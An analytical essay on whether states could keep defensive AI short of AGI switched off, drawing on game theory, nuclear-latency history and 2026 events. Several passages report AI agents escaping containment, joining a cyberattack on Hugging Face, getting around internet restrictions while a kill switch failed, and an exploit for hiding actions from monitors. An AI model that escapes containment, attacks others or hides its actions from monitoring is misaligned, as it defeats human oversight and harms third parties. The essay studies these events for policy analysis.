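# Would it be stable if every state built a defensive AI system short of AGI and kept it switched off?

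## The scenario and the conditions it must meet

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most or all of the economically and militarily relevant thinking that humans do. A system that could both draft a national budget and plan a naval campaign would qualify, but a chess program would not, however well it plays. Much of the writing on AGI and international security starts from the fear that a single state will build it first and use its lead to dominate the rest. One conceivable way out is a standoff in which every state builds an AI system good enough to defend itself but stops short of AGI for as long as the others do.

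Arland, Borovia and Cassia are three imaginary states. Arland and Borovia are large rivals, each with its own chip factories and data centres, while Cassia is a smaller neighbour that buys its chips abroad. Each state builds a defensive AI system that patches holes in the power grid's software, tracks incoming missiles and scans hospital records for signs of an engineered disease. Engineers in Arland and Borovia know roughly how to go further, by giving the system more computing power and a wider range of tasks and letting it work on improving itself. Cassia's engineers would need perhaps two more years to learn how. None of the three governments orders them to do so. Then Borovia's data centres start to use much more electricity, and Arland's intelligence service has to explain why.

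### Two readings of "switched off"

The scenario can mean that the defensive system itself is switched off. Arland finishes it, tests it, stores it in a bunker and starts it only under attack. The system gives no protection while it is off, and starting it takes time. That delay could be dangerous in a "flash war", which Miles Brundage's essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) describes as a war in which automated systems on both sides react to each other so fast that the damage is done before any human can step in. A government that expects such a war will want to start its system at the first alarm, and its neighbours may take this for a mobilisation.

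Alternatively, each state runs its defensive system continuously but stops short of developing AGI. This is the more realistic reading, since a state that has paid for a defensive system will want to use it. But "off" then describes a level of capability, which satellites cannot detect. The same engineers would work in the same buildings on much the same software whether or not they had developed AGI.

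In a bolder version of the dormant reading, states finish building an AGI and then store it. Bostrom (2026) recommends something similar for many of the cases he models, which is to move quickly to AGI capability and then pause before full deployment. But he recommends only a brief pause, whereas the standoff has no end date.

### Pieces of the idea in the literature

No published work seems to set out the whole standoff. The literature discusses its parts separately.

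Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* argues that the prudent course is not to build AGI, because nobody knows how to make a self-improving superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) safe. But it also argues that no world authority can stop everyone else from building AGI, and that without powerful AI humanity may fall to some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. Turchin concludes that AGI "must exist and non-exist simultaneously". He proposes using narrow AI, which excels at limited tasks and gets its strength from large amounts of data. Arland's shield is a system of this kind, but Turchin gives the narrow AI to one nuclear superpower, which uses it to police the whole world. He rates a balance between two powers as only "semi-stable", because each may rush to build superintelligence to gain a lead that the other can never close.

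Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four possible futures, and the standoff borrows from three of them. The abstention comes from an internationally agreed halt. The heavy investment in defensive technology comes from their discussion of a world of lightly regulated companies, much like today's. The mutual restraint comes from a world in which states threaten to sabotage any programme that gets too far ahead. They rate the risk of war as low under the halt and high under the threat of sabotage, so the risk in the standoff depends a good deal on whether Arland and Borovia hold off activating because of an agreement that both can check or because they fear attack.

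Other writers have proposed defences without asking states to stop developing AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make itself resilient whatever course AGI takes, and they explicitly do not propose slowing progress. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, monitor those programmes closely and harden their own societies. Mazarr's balance also requires both countries to keep developing AI so that neither falls decisively behind, whereas in the standoff both have stopped and each has to trust the other not to start again.

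### Equilibrium and stability

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Driving on the right is an example: when everybody does it, no single driver does better by moving to the left. In the standoff each state makes a comparison. Write u(wait | others wait) for what a state gets by waiting while the rest wait, and u(activate | others wait) for what it gets by activating AGI alone. Universal waiting is a Nash equilibrium if, for every state,

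u(wait | others wait) ≥ u(activate | others wait).

The standoff is an equilibrium if no state can gain by leaving it on its own, but an equilibrium may not be stable. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay of August 2026, uses a game called the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but a hunter whose partner deserts him would have done better to catch a rabbit. Both hunting the stag and both chasing rabbits are equilibria, and a little doubt about one's partner can be enough to move the pair from the stag to the rabbits, which leaves both worse off. To be a stable equilibrium, the standoff must therefore also survive false alarms, political shocks and new technology.

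A state's temptation to leave the arrangement depends on the first-mover advantage, which is what it gains by reaching AGI before its rivals. An inventor who files a patent one day before a rival has this kind of advantage, because the first to file owns the whole invention. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks the advantage could be enormous. He thinks a state that is months behind might never catch up, so he expects any arms control around superintelligence to be extremely unstable.

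James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts this. His argument rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, which a state can get from missile submarines hidden at sea. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. To remove that security, AGI would have to enable either a near-perfect defence or a strike that destroys every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at once, with no chance of a full rehearsal. Fearon considers both unlikely. If he is right, a state gains less by moving first than Aschenbrenner supposes, and waiting is easier. But this applies only to states with nuclear weapons or a reliable nuclear ally. If Cassia has neither, it has as much to fear from Borovia's AGI as before.

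In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Fearon gives the example of Russia, whose worry about American missile defences appears to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that such defences cannot stop. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, applies the idea to what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", the period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She thinks this period is more dangerous than the arrival of AGI and would prefer states to pass through it quickly and openly. The standoff would keep every state in that zone indefinitely.

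Her argument is a strong objection to a secretive standoff, but a weaker one to a standoff in which states can observe each other's test results and use of computing power, since that is the remedy she proposes. Turchin even sees some benefit in uncertainty, because two powers that cannot tell which is stronger may both refrain from attacking. That might keep Arland from starting a war with Borovia, but it gives Arland no reason to stop improving its system and may give it a reason to do so faster.

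### Six conditions

1. "Off" must be possible, and other states must be able to recognise it. The commentator Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* sets out to answer, argues that for anyone who fears AGI, making it and "firing" it are a single act, so that nothing corresponds to a missile waiting in its silo. Recognition is no easier. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold "potentially unknowable", and experts draw it in different places. Fearon stretches the term AGI to cover even current systems. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, reserves it for AI capable of improving itself autonomously. Arland could be over the line by Fearon's usage and well short of it by Mueller's.

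2. Defence must protect a state without threatening its neighbours. If Arland and Borovia buy the same grid equipment, Arland's list of holes to patch is also a list of ways into Borovia's grid. Defence must also work, and here the prospects differ from one kind of attack to another. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about biological weapons, which look much easier to make than to defend against. Fearon guesses that in land war AGI would favour the defender, because attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire.

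3. Waiting must pay if the others wait. This is the inequality above, and the answer turns on how a government weighs the prize against the danger of catastrophe. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, for instance, finds that mutual sabotage wins out in a simple one-round game and that shared catastrophic risks could create the conditions for cooperation. Waiting has costs of its own as well. Bostrom compares the development of superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, and a government that sees things his way will not wait for long.

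4. Fear must not reward moving first. Arland may sincerely prefer to wait as long as Borovia waits and still activate, because it no longer believes that Borovia will. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the extreme case, in which a state launches an unfinished and unsafe AGI simply to prevent its rival from deploying first. What leaders believe matters more here than what is true, as Mueller points out. Even if Fearon is right about the second strike, his argument calms nobody who has not accepted it.

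5. The line must hold as technology changes. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", and unevenly, with some fields far ahead of others. He finds this reassuring, since no single moment would then offer anyone total dominance. For the standoff it is awkward. Each routine upgrade of Arland's shield could bring it a little nearer to AGI without anybody having decided on activation. A limit on chips would not settle the matter either, because better algorithms, as Brundage notes, get more out of the same hardware.

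6. Rivals must see a breach and answer it in time. The relevant quantity is breakout time, which runs from a state's decision to build the forbidden capability to the moment it has it. The time needed to detect the dash, added to the time needed to respond, has to come to less than that. The states that could build a nuclear weapon quickly and have not done so are the obvious precedent, but nuclear programmes have large and distinctive plants. Kreps observes that progress in AI sits in datasets, private code and private computing clusters, and Brundage thinks that the strategic situation could change within weeks or months.

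Only the third condition determines whether universal waiting is an equilibrium. The others mostly affect how long it would last, and they must hold for every state at once, which is hard to achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that each state has a 1 percent chance per year of activating AGI, by choice or by accident, and that these chances are independent. With three states, the probability of at least one activation within ten years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. With thirty states, it is about 95 percent. The risk in a real standoff might be lower if a breach became harder as more states watched for it, or higher if one state's fear spread to the others.

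### The starting point in December 2026

The world of December 2026 is very different from that of Arland, Borovia and Cassia. Advanced models already run at large scale as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Private firms, mostly in the United States and China, operate most of these models, so companies mostly control whatever off switches exist. Kreps and colleagues warned in 2025 that companies follow timetables and incentives that can differ from those of their governments, which makes it harder for a state to signal restraint and be believed. Most other countries have no frontier system to hold back, and would have to build or borrow a defensive system before they could join a standoff as equals. Some models may also have already reached AGI. *AGI is Here* argued that an earlier generation of models was "minimum viable AGI", just general enough to deserve the name.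 If so, a standoff could not begin with every state stopping short of AGI. Governments would have to agree on a higher threshold or get companies to turn off systems that their customers use every day.

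## Whether an AI system can be built and left off

Arland's government could promise to keep its AI system off and mean any of three things by it. It could build the data centres and train no model. It could train a model, save it to disk and shut down the servers. Or it could run the model every day and limit either what the model may do without permission or how many kinds of task it can handle. For Arland the three would compare roughly like this:

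| | Untrained | Stored | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Arland has | Data centres, chips, data, staff | A finished model on disk | A finished model at work |
| What remains to be done | Train and test a model | Load the model and connect it | Lift permissions, or train further |
| Time to activation | Months | Hours, or days with checks | Minutes for permissions, weeks or months for training |
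| What a rival could observe | Buildings and chip purchases, then a jump in power use | Almost nothing | Steady power use, whatever the limits |
| Protection meanwhile | None | None until start-up | As much as the limits allow |

A model is mostly its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. In the untrained case, Arland has no weights. Its team knows what to do next but still has months of work ahead. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and trade records may reveal the chips, but an idle data centre looks the same whether its owner plans to build AGI or forecast the weather. When training starts, power use jumps and stays high, which gives Borovia some time to notice before the model is finished.

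A stored model is much closer to use. Staff load the weights onto servers and connect the servers to the radars and the grid. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit connection can transfer in under half an hour. Checking that the model still works after years in storage would take longer. Borovia would have little evidence of any of this. Its best chance to detect the model was during the training run, because a bunker holding a few disks gives off no heat for it to detect.

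How quickly a state can remove a restriction on its model depends largely on the kind of restriction. A limit on autonomy consists of permissions, which determine whether the model can send commands to the grid, reach the internet or start copies of itself without a person's approval. An administrator can lift that limit in minutes. A limit on generality is in the model's weights. If Arland trained its model only on network traffic and radar tracks, it would have to train again to get a model that can plan a naval campaign.

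### Hunter Ash's argument

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length Hunter Ash's argument that making AGI and "firing" it are one act. The argument starts from nuclear deterrence. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them. Each side expects that if it fires, the other side's missiles will destroy its cities, so neither fires.

Ash describes himself as about as far from an AI safety advocate as anyone can be, but he reasons from the advocates' premise that AGI may escape human control as soon as it exists. On that premise, a state that wants to abstain can't build AGI at all, so it has nothing to respond with if a rival cheats. If the rival secretly builds one, turns it on and finds that it obeys, the abstaining state has lost, because it is too late to start its own programme. Ash concludes that "there is no pause button" and that abstaining makes sense only for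 someone who puts the chance of catastrophe well above 50 percent.

The essay that quotes him uses a stag hunt model to dispute the 50 percent figure. Whether making and firing are one act is a separate question, mostly about engineering.

### What happens during training

Taken literally, Ash's premise is false. A finished model is a file, and a file does nothing until somebody runs it on a computer. But developers have to run a large model to train it, usually in stages. The model first learns to predict text, and its predictions go only to the training program. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, often by writing and executing code. A scoring system grades the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

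Testing a model also involves running it. OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes the company's system for halting models, counts the sampling done for training and evaluation as inference, the usual word for running a model to get output. So Arland could not truthfully claim to have a finished AGI that it had never switched on. Only an untrained system would never have been run. Arland could stop after the text-prediction stage and store the model before it had taken any actions, but its defence would then be half-finished and its ability unknown.

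Arland could not skip the tests either, because they are how developers learn what they have made. A state that stored an untested model would not know whether it was an AGI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that on 7 August the company judged that a model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI needed further evaluations to settle the matter, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September.

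Even thorough tests miss some failures. When OpenAI's staff began using a model built for very long tasks, it failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught, and the company suspended access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." It recommends close monitoring during use, which isn't possible for a model that is kept switched off.

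Ash's premise therefore depends on how dangerous these early runs are, and some recent evidence supports him. Kahn (2026) recounts in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that in July 2026 thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of the closed environment in which the company was testing them, and hundreds took part in a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had not released those agents to anyone. Its *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans" for any model at the Critical level. In September OpenAI went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

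Still, OpenAI found the agents and shut them down. Making an AGI and firing it would be a single act only if its first run could not be stopped. A footnote in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions a nuclear parallel. While the first atomic bomb was being built, people seriously feared that setting it off could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Had that been true, testing a bomb and firing it would have been the same act, and Ash's contrast between the two technologies would disappear. The bomb's builders were able to calculate beforehand that the probability was small.

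Nobody can yet do the equivalent calculation for AGI. OpenAI wants safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries, but admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Ash's argument may hold only for an AGI that could defeat its containment on the first run, and a state would have to train its system to find out whether it was that capable.

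If the training goes well, Ash's other claim also weakens, because a state with a stored AGI can return fire, in his sense, within hours. Whether that is soon enough depends on what a rival can do in those hours. The model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that the first superintelligence to come online can defeat any later one or prevent it from arising, in which case a stored system is useless to whoever starts it second. If Fearon is right that nuclear submarines would survive the arrival of AGI, a lead of a few hours matters much less. Ash's claim is strongest against an untrained system, whose owner needs months to reply.

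### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI can pause work on its models, and did so twice in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It announced this on 18 August, after the two weeks had ended but while its largest planned run was still on hold. The second pause began on 20 September, when a model under test got around the controls that kept it off the internet, and lasted until 1 October. "All inference for our most capable models remains stopped," wrote Micah Carroll of OpenAI in a post that Kahn quotes. For a few days, some of the strongest AI models in the world were switched off, much as the standoff would require.

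OpenAI also held a finished model back from the public. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. Withholding a model is a weaker restraint than leaving it off, since the company can still run it internally.

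In the September stop, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safeguards from research to release, including a central halt mechanism that can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed the mechanism to cut off output even if it breaks down itself.

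The 35 seconds start only once someone has decided to stop the model. Under the procedure that OpenAI described in August, the monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An hour is quick for a company, but it would be far too long in the flash war that Brundage describes.

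The pauses are a fairly good answer to Ash on the engineering. A developer stopped its strongest models, repaired the security around them and started them again. OpenAI complained in August of "great cost and delays" from the new safeguards, but it lost no models by waiting. The pauses are much weaker evidence about rival states.

OpenAI's eleven-day pause for repairs is poor evidence about whether a state would keep its system off, partly because the motives differ. OpenAI stopped because it did not trust its own containment, and it resumed once it did. A state in the standoff would have to keep its system off even after its engineers had declared it safe, when the temptation to use it would be greatest.

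OpenAI's pause also bound nobody else. After the first pause, its competitor Anthropic said that its own guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Neither firm was stopping altogether. OpenAI could risk falling two weeks behind Anthropic, since the worst likely result was a loss of customers. Arland's generals might be less willing to fall two weeks behind Borovia.

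Outsiders may also learn late that a system has been switched back on. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but announced this only on 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that relied on public statements would have believed for three weeks that the models were off. That is a very long delay compared with the hours it takes to start a stored model.

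OpenAI has given outsiders some access, on its own terms. It did not give its logs to members of Congress, The Next Web (2026) reported in September, but it let two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, carry out a pilot review. They found, among other things, an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, Reuters reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes an arrangement in which METR and three other organisations evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site. Arland would have to open a military programme to Borovia's inspectors in the same way.

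A company is also subject to a government. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill still in committee in September, would let the US homeland security secretary order a model shut down after certain incidents. No official could give that order to both Arland and Borovia. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers, government measures and international collaboration so that safety keeps pace with capability. OpenAI does not present its own pauses as a substitute for agreement.

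### Why a stored system defends poorly

A state that can keep a system switched off may still not want to. OpenAI says AI can help with cyber defence by finding and fixing software flaws, detecting intrusions and responding to attacks. All of that takes a running model, and most of it has to happen before the attack. An intruder may sit inside a power company's network for months before doing any damage. If Arland starts its system only when the power fails, the intruder will already be inside the network and the flaws will still be unfixed.

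Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, shows how long a security flaw can remain exploitable. An error in its source code was corrected in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but no new version was released at the time. During the autumn pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences and found that attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on affected systems, Reuters reports. If Arland had put its shield into storage in March 2026, the shield would have found nothing, and Arland's hospitals would have depended on somebody else's model to find the flaw.

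An intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, so a tracking system that needs hours to start will miss it. Missile tracking may otherwise suit a stored system better, since the physics of a missile's flight does not change from year to year.

A stored system also goes out of date, because its weights reflect the software and attacks that existed when Arland trained it. Turchin expects a decisive advantage from narrow AI to last no more than about a year. OpenAI describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may favour defenders over attackers. The system would go out of date more slowly if every state really had stopped, because states' attack tools would stop improving too. But criminals and ordinary software companies are not part of the standoff, and new programs bring new flaws. Arland would have to run the system from time to time to learn whether it still worked,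 and to Borovia each test would look much like a launch.

Stored weights have another weakness that warheads lack, because people can copy them. A thief who copies the weights gets the whole result of the training run, and the owner, who would notice a missing warhead, may never notice the theft because the original is still there. Two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive. The thief would need servers to run the model, which might delay Cassia but would not delay Borovia. AI companies take the danger seriously. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds measures to secure model weights in eleven developers' policies, compared with nine that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

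Copying can also help the owner. Arland could keep copies of its AGI's weights in five bunkers so that no single strike destroys them all, as a navy spreads its missiles among submarines. But every bunker is one more place to steal from. And if Arland later agreed to give up its AGI, it couldn't prove that there was no sixth copy, even if it deleted all five in front of witnesses, whereas inspectors who watch a crew take a warhead apart at least know that this warhead is gone.

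### Turchin's narrow AI nanny

A state that wants protection in ordinary times will therefore prefer a restricted system to a stored one. Turchin proposes a restricted system, which he derives from his formula that AGI must both exist and not exist. The formula comes from TRIZ, a method of solving problems by reducing them to their core contradictions. His case against building AGI rests on ordinary engineering caution. He argues that nobody should build an explosive system whose behaviour they cannot predict or test in steps, and points out that even the designers of a nuclear bomb want a predictable chain reaction.

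An AGI stored on a disk would literally satisfy the formula, since it exists and does nothing. Turchin does not consider this, and it would not serve his purpose, because a stored file cannot police anybody. He looks for AI that lacks some part of what makes AGI dangerous. It might lack agency and work only as an extension of a human mind, as in Elon Musk's plans for brain implants. It might not be wholly artificial, if engineers could copy a human brain into a computer. Or it might lack general intelligence, as his narrow AI does.

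Ben Goertzel coined the term "AI Nanny" for a system that watches over humanity and prevents dangerous technology. Goertzel's nanny is superintelligent, and Turchin objects that it would be as hard to control as what it guards against. Turchin's own version is a narrow AI that one superpower uses to police the world. He expects an intelligence service, probably American or Chinese, to build it in secret, gain a decisive advantage over other states and then use it to predict who might build an unauthorised AGI and stop them. He calls the plan dangerous but realistic.

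His best example of what a narrow machine can do is the bombe, the electromechanical device that British codebreakers used during the Second World War to test guesses about the settings of the German Enigma cipher. It could do nothing else, yet it gave the Allies a great advantage in information, though it had to run month after month to be of any use.

Turchin's nanny reconciles the two halves of his formula, but only by putting one state in charge of all the others, and no state holds that position in the standoff. A more modest arrangement would give each state a nanny for its own territory, so that Arland's system would monitor Arland's companies and laboratories for signs of an AGI project. That would deal with rogue firms, but it would do little to reassure Borovia, which worries mainly about the government running Arland's nanny.

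The proposal also assumes that narrow AI is capable enough, which was easier to believe when Turchin wrote. Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cyber capability, is a general-purpose model, and OpenAI expects models to drive most security work soon, "including defending against other models". A nanny limited to network traffic might miss attacks devised by a general model. Arland could accept the resulting losses and keep its system narrow, or it could broaden the system a little each year to keep up.

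## States that could build a weapon quickly and did not

The closest precedent for leaving AGI switched off comes from countries that could have built a nuclear bomb fairly quickly and did not. To make a nuclear bomb, a state has to obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium, build it into an explosive device and fit the device to a missile or an aircraft. Obtaining the material is by far the hardest part. A state that can already enrich uranium to weapons grade, or separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, could have a bomb fairly soon after deciding to build one. Political scientists call this position nuclear latency. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann, 2024) counts 33 countries that have had such technology since the 1940s. Only ten countries have ever built a bomb.

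### Deterrence without weapons

Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, traces the hope that potential weapons might keep the peace to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan to put the world's nuclear plants under an international authority. The authority could not have defended a plant against the army of the country where it stood, so the planners proposed to spread the plants among the great powers. If one government seized the plants on its territory, its rivals would seize theirs, and it would have gained nothing.

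Jonathan Schell, a writer who campaigned for disarmament, turned this idea into a full scheme in *The Abolition* (1984). A treaty would require states to dismantle all their nuclear warheads but let them keep up "considerable preparations" for making new ones, at an agreed level of readiness. Schell wrote, in a passage that Ford quotes, that "factory would deter factory" and "blueprint would deter blueprint." If one state broke the treaty and built an arsenal, the states it threatened would build theirs, and the world would return to the balance of terror. A government that could see this coming would have no reason to break the treaty.

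Schell wanted to abolish nuclear weapons without founding a world government, and he thought this was possible because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build them. A hostile critic in The New York Review of Books objected that everyone would still be living under nuclear deterrence. Schell did not change his mind about rearmament, and in a later essay, *The Power of Abolition*, he argues that if a great power such as Russia violated an abolition agreement, other countries could do nothing to stop it except rearm.

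He also wanted states to keep their defences. A cheat could build only a small, untested force in secret, and a large, well-tested missile defence would have a fair chance of stopping it. Arland and Borovia are attempting something very close to this by combining abstention with a working shield. But the arsenals that law-abiding states rebuilt in a hurry would also be small, and some analysts cited by Ford worry that the cheat's own missile defences could stop them.

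After the Cold War, the idea came back under a new name, the "virtual nuclear arsenal". A 1993 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the term, and so did *Virtual nuclear arsenals* (Mazarr, 1995). Michael Mazarr, who has since proposed a "Resilient Equilibrium" for AI, described a less drastic version in a book he edited in 1997. Each state would take its weapons apart and store the warheads, missiles, guidance sets and nuclear material separately, ready to reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks.

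Schell's scheme is like an AI system that a state has not yet trained, and Mazarr's is like a finished model in storage. The faster a state can rebuild its weapons, the less it has disarmed. In 1993 James Woolsey, then head of the CIA, said of India and Pakistan that there was very little difference between having assembled a weapon and being able to assemble one within a few days.

Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, rejected both versions. "Factories cannot deter factories from producing their goods," he wrote. He thought only finished weapons could deter. He worried that before anyone had finished one, an aggressor could seize a city such as Hamburg and then dare its rivals to fight a nuclear war to get it back.

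### Schelling's nervous world

In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), Thomas Schelling, an economist whose work shaped Cold War thinking about deterrence, went further and argued that such a world would be more dangerous than one with nuclear weapons. He points out that disarmed states could still rearm, and compares them to Switzerland, which does not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The United States took about five years to build its first two bombs, but India, which has built them before, might need only a few weeks.

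Inspectors could not rule out a head start either, because enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of a refrigerator. Schelling believes that a responsible government would make sure it had some available in a crisis, and would have to assume that other responsible governments had done the same.

Suppose a major war breaks out or looks likely. Each government expects the others to start rearming, so it starts too. The first to finish has the world's only nuclear weapons, but only for a short time, because its enemies are close behind. Schelling lists some things it might do "in the interest of self-defense". It could bomb the enemy's laboratories and plutonium stores while demanding surrender. It could threaten a nuclear attack unless the enemy let its agents in to find and dismantle the programme. Or it could try to kill the enemy's leaders.

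Even in peacetime, fear of losing this race would lead governments to keep rearmament plans ready for immediate use, practise them regularly and list their rivals' plants as targets. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," Schelling writes, and he calls the result "a nervous world". His argument applies almost unchanged to Arland and Borovia, provided that whoever activates AGI first can stop the others from following.

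Political scientist Scott Sagan replied in the same issue of *Daedalus* with *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament* (2009). He accepts that a race could happen, but points out that the ability to rearm is also "a potential source of stability", because each state knows that if it rushes, others may rush too. He also expects stricter enforcement, because great powers with large arsenals can be complacent about a state that cheats on a small scale, trusting their own weapons to deter it, but a single hidden bomb would alarm them all if they had no such weapons.

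Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, doubted that the world's leaders would have the "long-sighted wisdom" that weaponless deterrence requires. Sagan answers that a world with many nuclear arsenals demands just as much wisdom, and that a lapse there would do far more harm. This is a good reply about nuclear weapons, but it is weaker for AGI if Hunter Ash is right that a lapse could be fatal even when nobody else has AGI.

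Mazarr thought it highly unlikely that states would adopt plans to fire each weapon as soon as they had assembled it. Ford is unconvinced, because a state about to lose its brief monopoly would have strong reasons to ignore its plans. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, suggested that the weapons states readied early in a crisis would stabilize the rest of the race. Ford asks why states should give up ready weapons in the first place if they are so stabilizing.

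The race would matter much less if no attack could destroy a state's ability to rebuild. The winner would then gain little by striking, because the losers would still finish their weapons and retaliate. Schell considered this ability essential, and the physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz believe that deep tunnels could do much to protect it. Ford thinks protection is harder because separating a weapon's parts gives an attacker more targets. To remove a missile on a submarine at sea, an attacker has to destroy the missile or the submarine. If the warhead is in a depot, the missile in a warehouse and the submarine at a pier, the attacker can hit any of them, the port, or the transport between them. Inspections make this worse because they reveal to everyone where the parts are.

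States would also have to be able to rebuild their weapons at roughly equal speeds, which they currently can't. Russia remanufactures its warheads continually, while the United States maintains old ones, so Russia can probably make new plutonium cores much faster. Ford expects disarmed states to compete over how quickly they could rearm. Acton (2016) asks under what conditions states would have little incentive to rearm merely because they feared an adversary might. Equal rebuilding speeds and rebuilding programmes that can survive an attack seem to be two such conditions, and both are hard to arrange.

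Schelling's essay contains some evidence against his own conclusion. He counts about eight wars between 1945 and 2009 in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them, which he credits to a taboo. Bollfrass (2009) notes in *Freezer Burn, Part II* that Schelling's objection depends on nuclear weapons being irresistible in a major crisis, and the record suggests that governments can resist them. But few of those wars threatened the nuclear-armed side with destruction. The closest case to Schelling's race was the 1991 war, when Iraq was rushing to build a bomb but the United States and its allies could defeat it quickly by conventional means.

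### What latent states have done

The race Schelling described has never happened. South Africa is the only country to have built a nuclear arsenal and given it up, so all the evidence on states that could build a weapon quickly comes from a world in which some states already have them.

Fuhrmann and a team that included nuclear engineers spent years looking for every plant ever built to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, from small laboratories to commercial works, and found about 250. Lodgaard, a Norwegian researcher, gives the breakdown by country for 1939 to 2012 in a note on Fuhrmann's book. Thirteen countries could produce only laboratory amounts of bomb material. Ten could make enough for at least one bomb but did not build any, and another ten became nuclear powers. So half of the twenty states that could make enough material for a bomb went on to build weapons. That is discouraging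 for a standoff in which every state must hold back, although some of the ten that built weapons, such as the United States during the Second World War, never intended to stop short of a weapon.

The book's opening chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, describes three ways in which a state might gain from latency:

- It can threaten to build a bomb. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would do so if anyone attacked it, and said that the decision "depends least of all on Yugoslavia".
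- It can threaten to build a bomb and then use it, so that retaliation comes late but still comes. Japan's neighbours have to allow for this in any long war.
- It can leave others unsure whether it has a bomb already. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, feared that Iraq might use a nuclear device on his troops. Iraq had none, but it had begun a crash programme to build one by April.

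In each case, an attacker may hope to win before the bomb is ready. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in a little over a month in 1939, and probably no non-nuclear country today could assemble a weapon in time to stop an invasion that quick.

Fuhrmann tested whether latency helps in practice by examining pairs of rival states between 1946 and 2010. He measured how similarly the two voted at the United Nations, and compared the change after one of them became latent with the change in similar pairs where neither had. He also separated states that were racing to build a bomb from restrained states, which only kept the option open. The rivals' foreign policies became 8 to 12 percent more alike when the latent state was restrained, an effect that lasted at least six years, and 10 to 32 percent less alike when it was racing. Restrained latent states also had fewer international crises,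 and their rivals were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. States that raced ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

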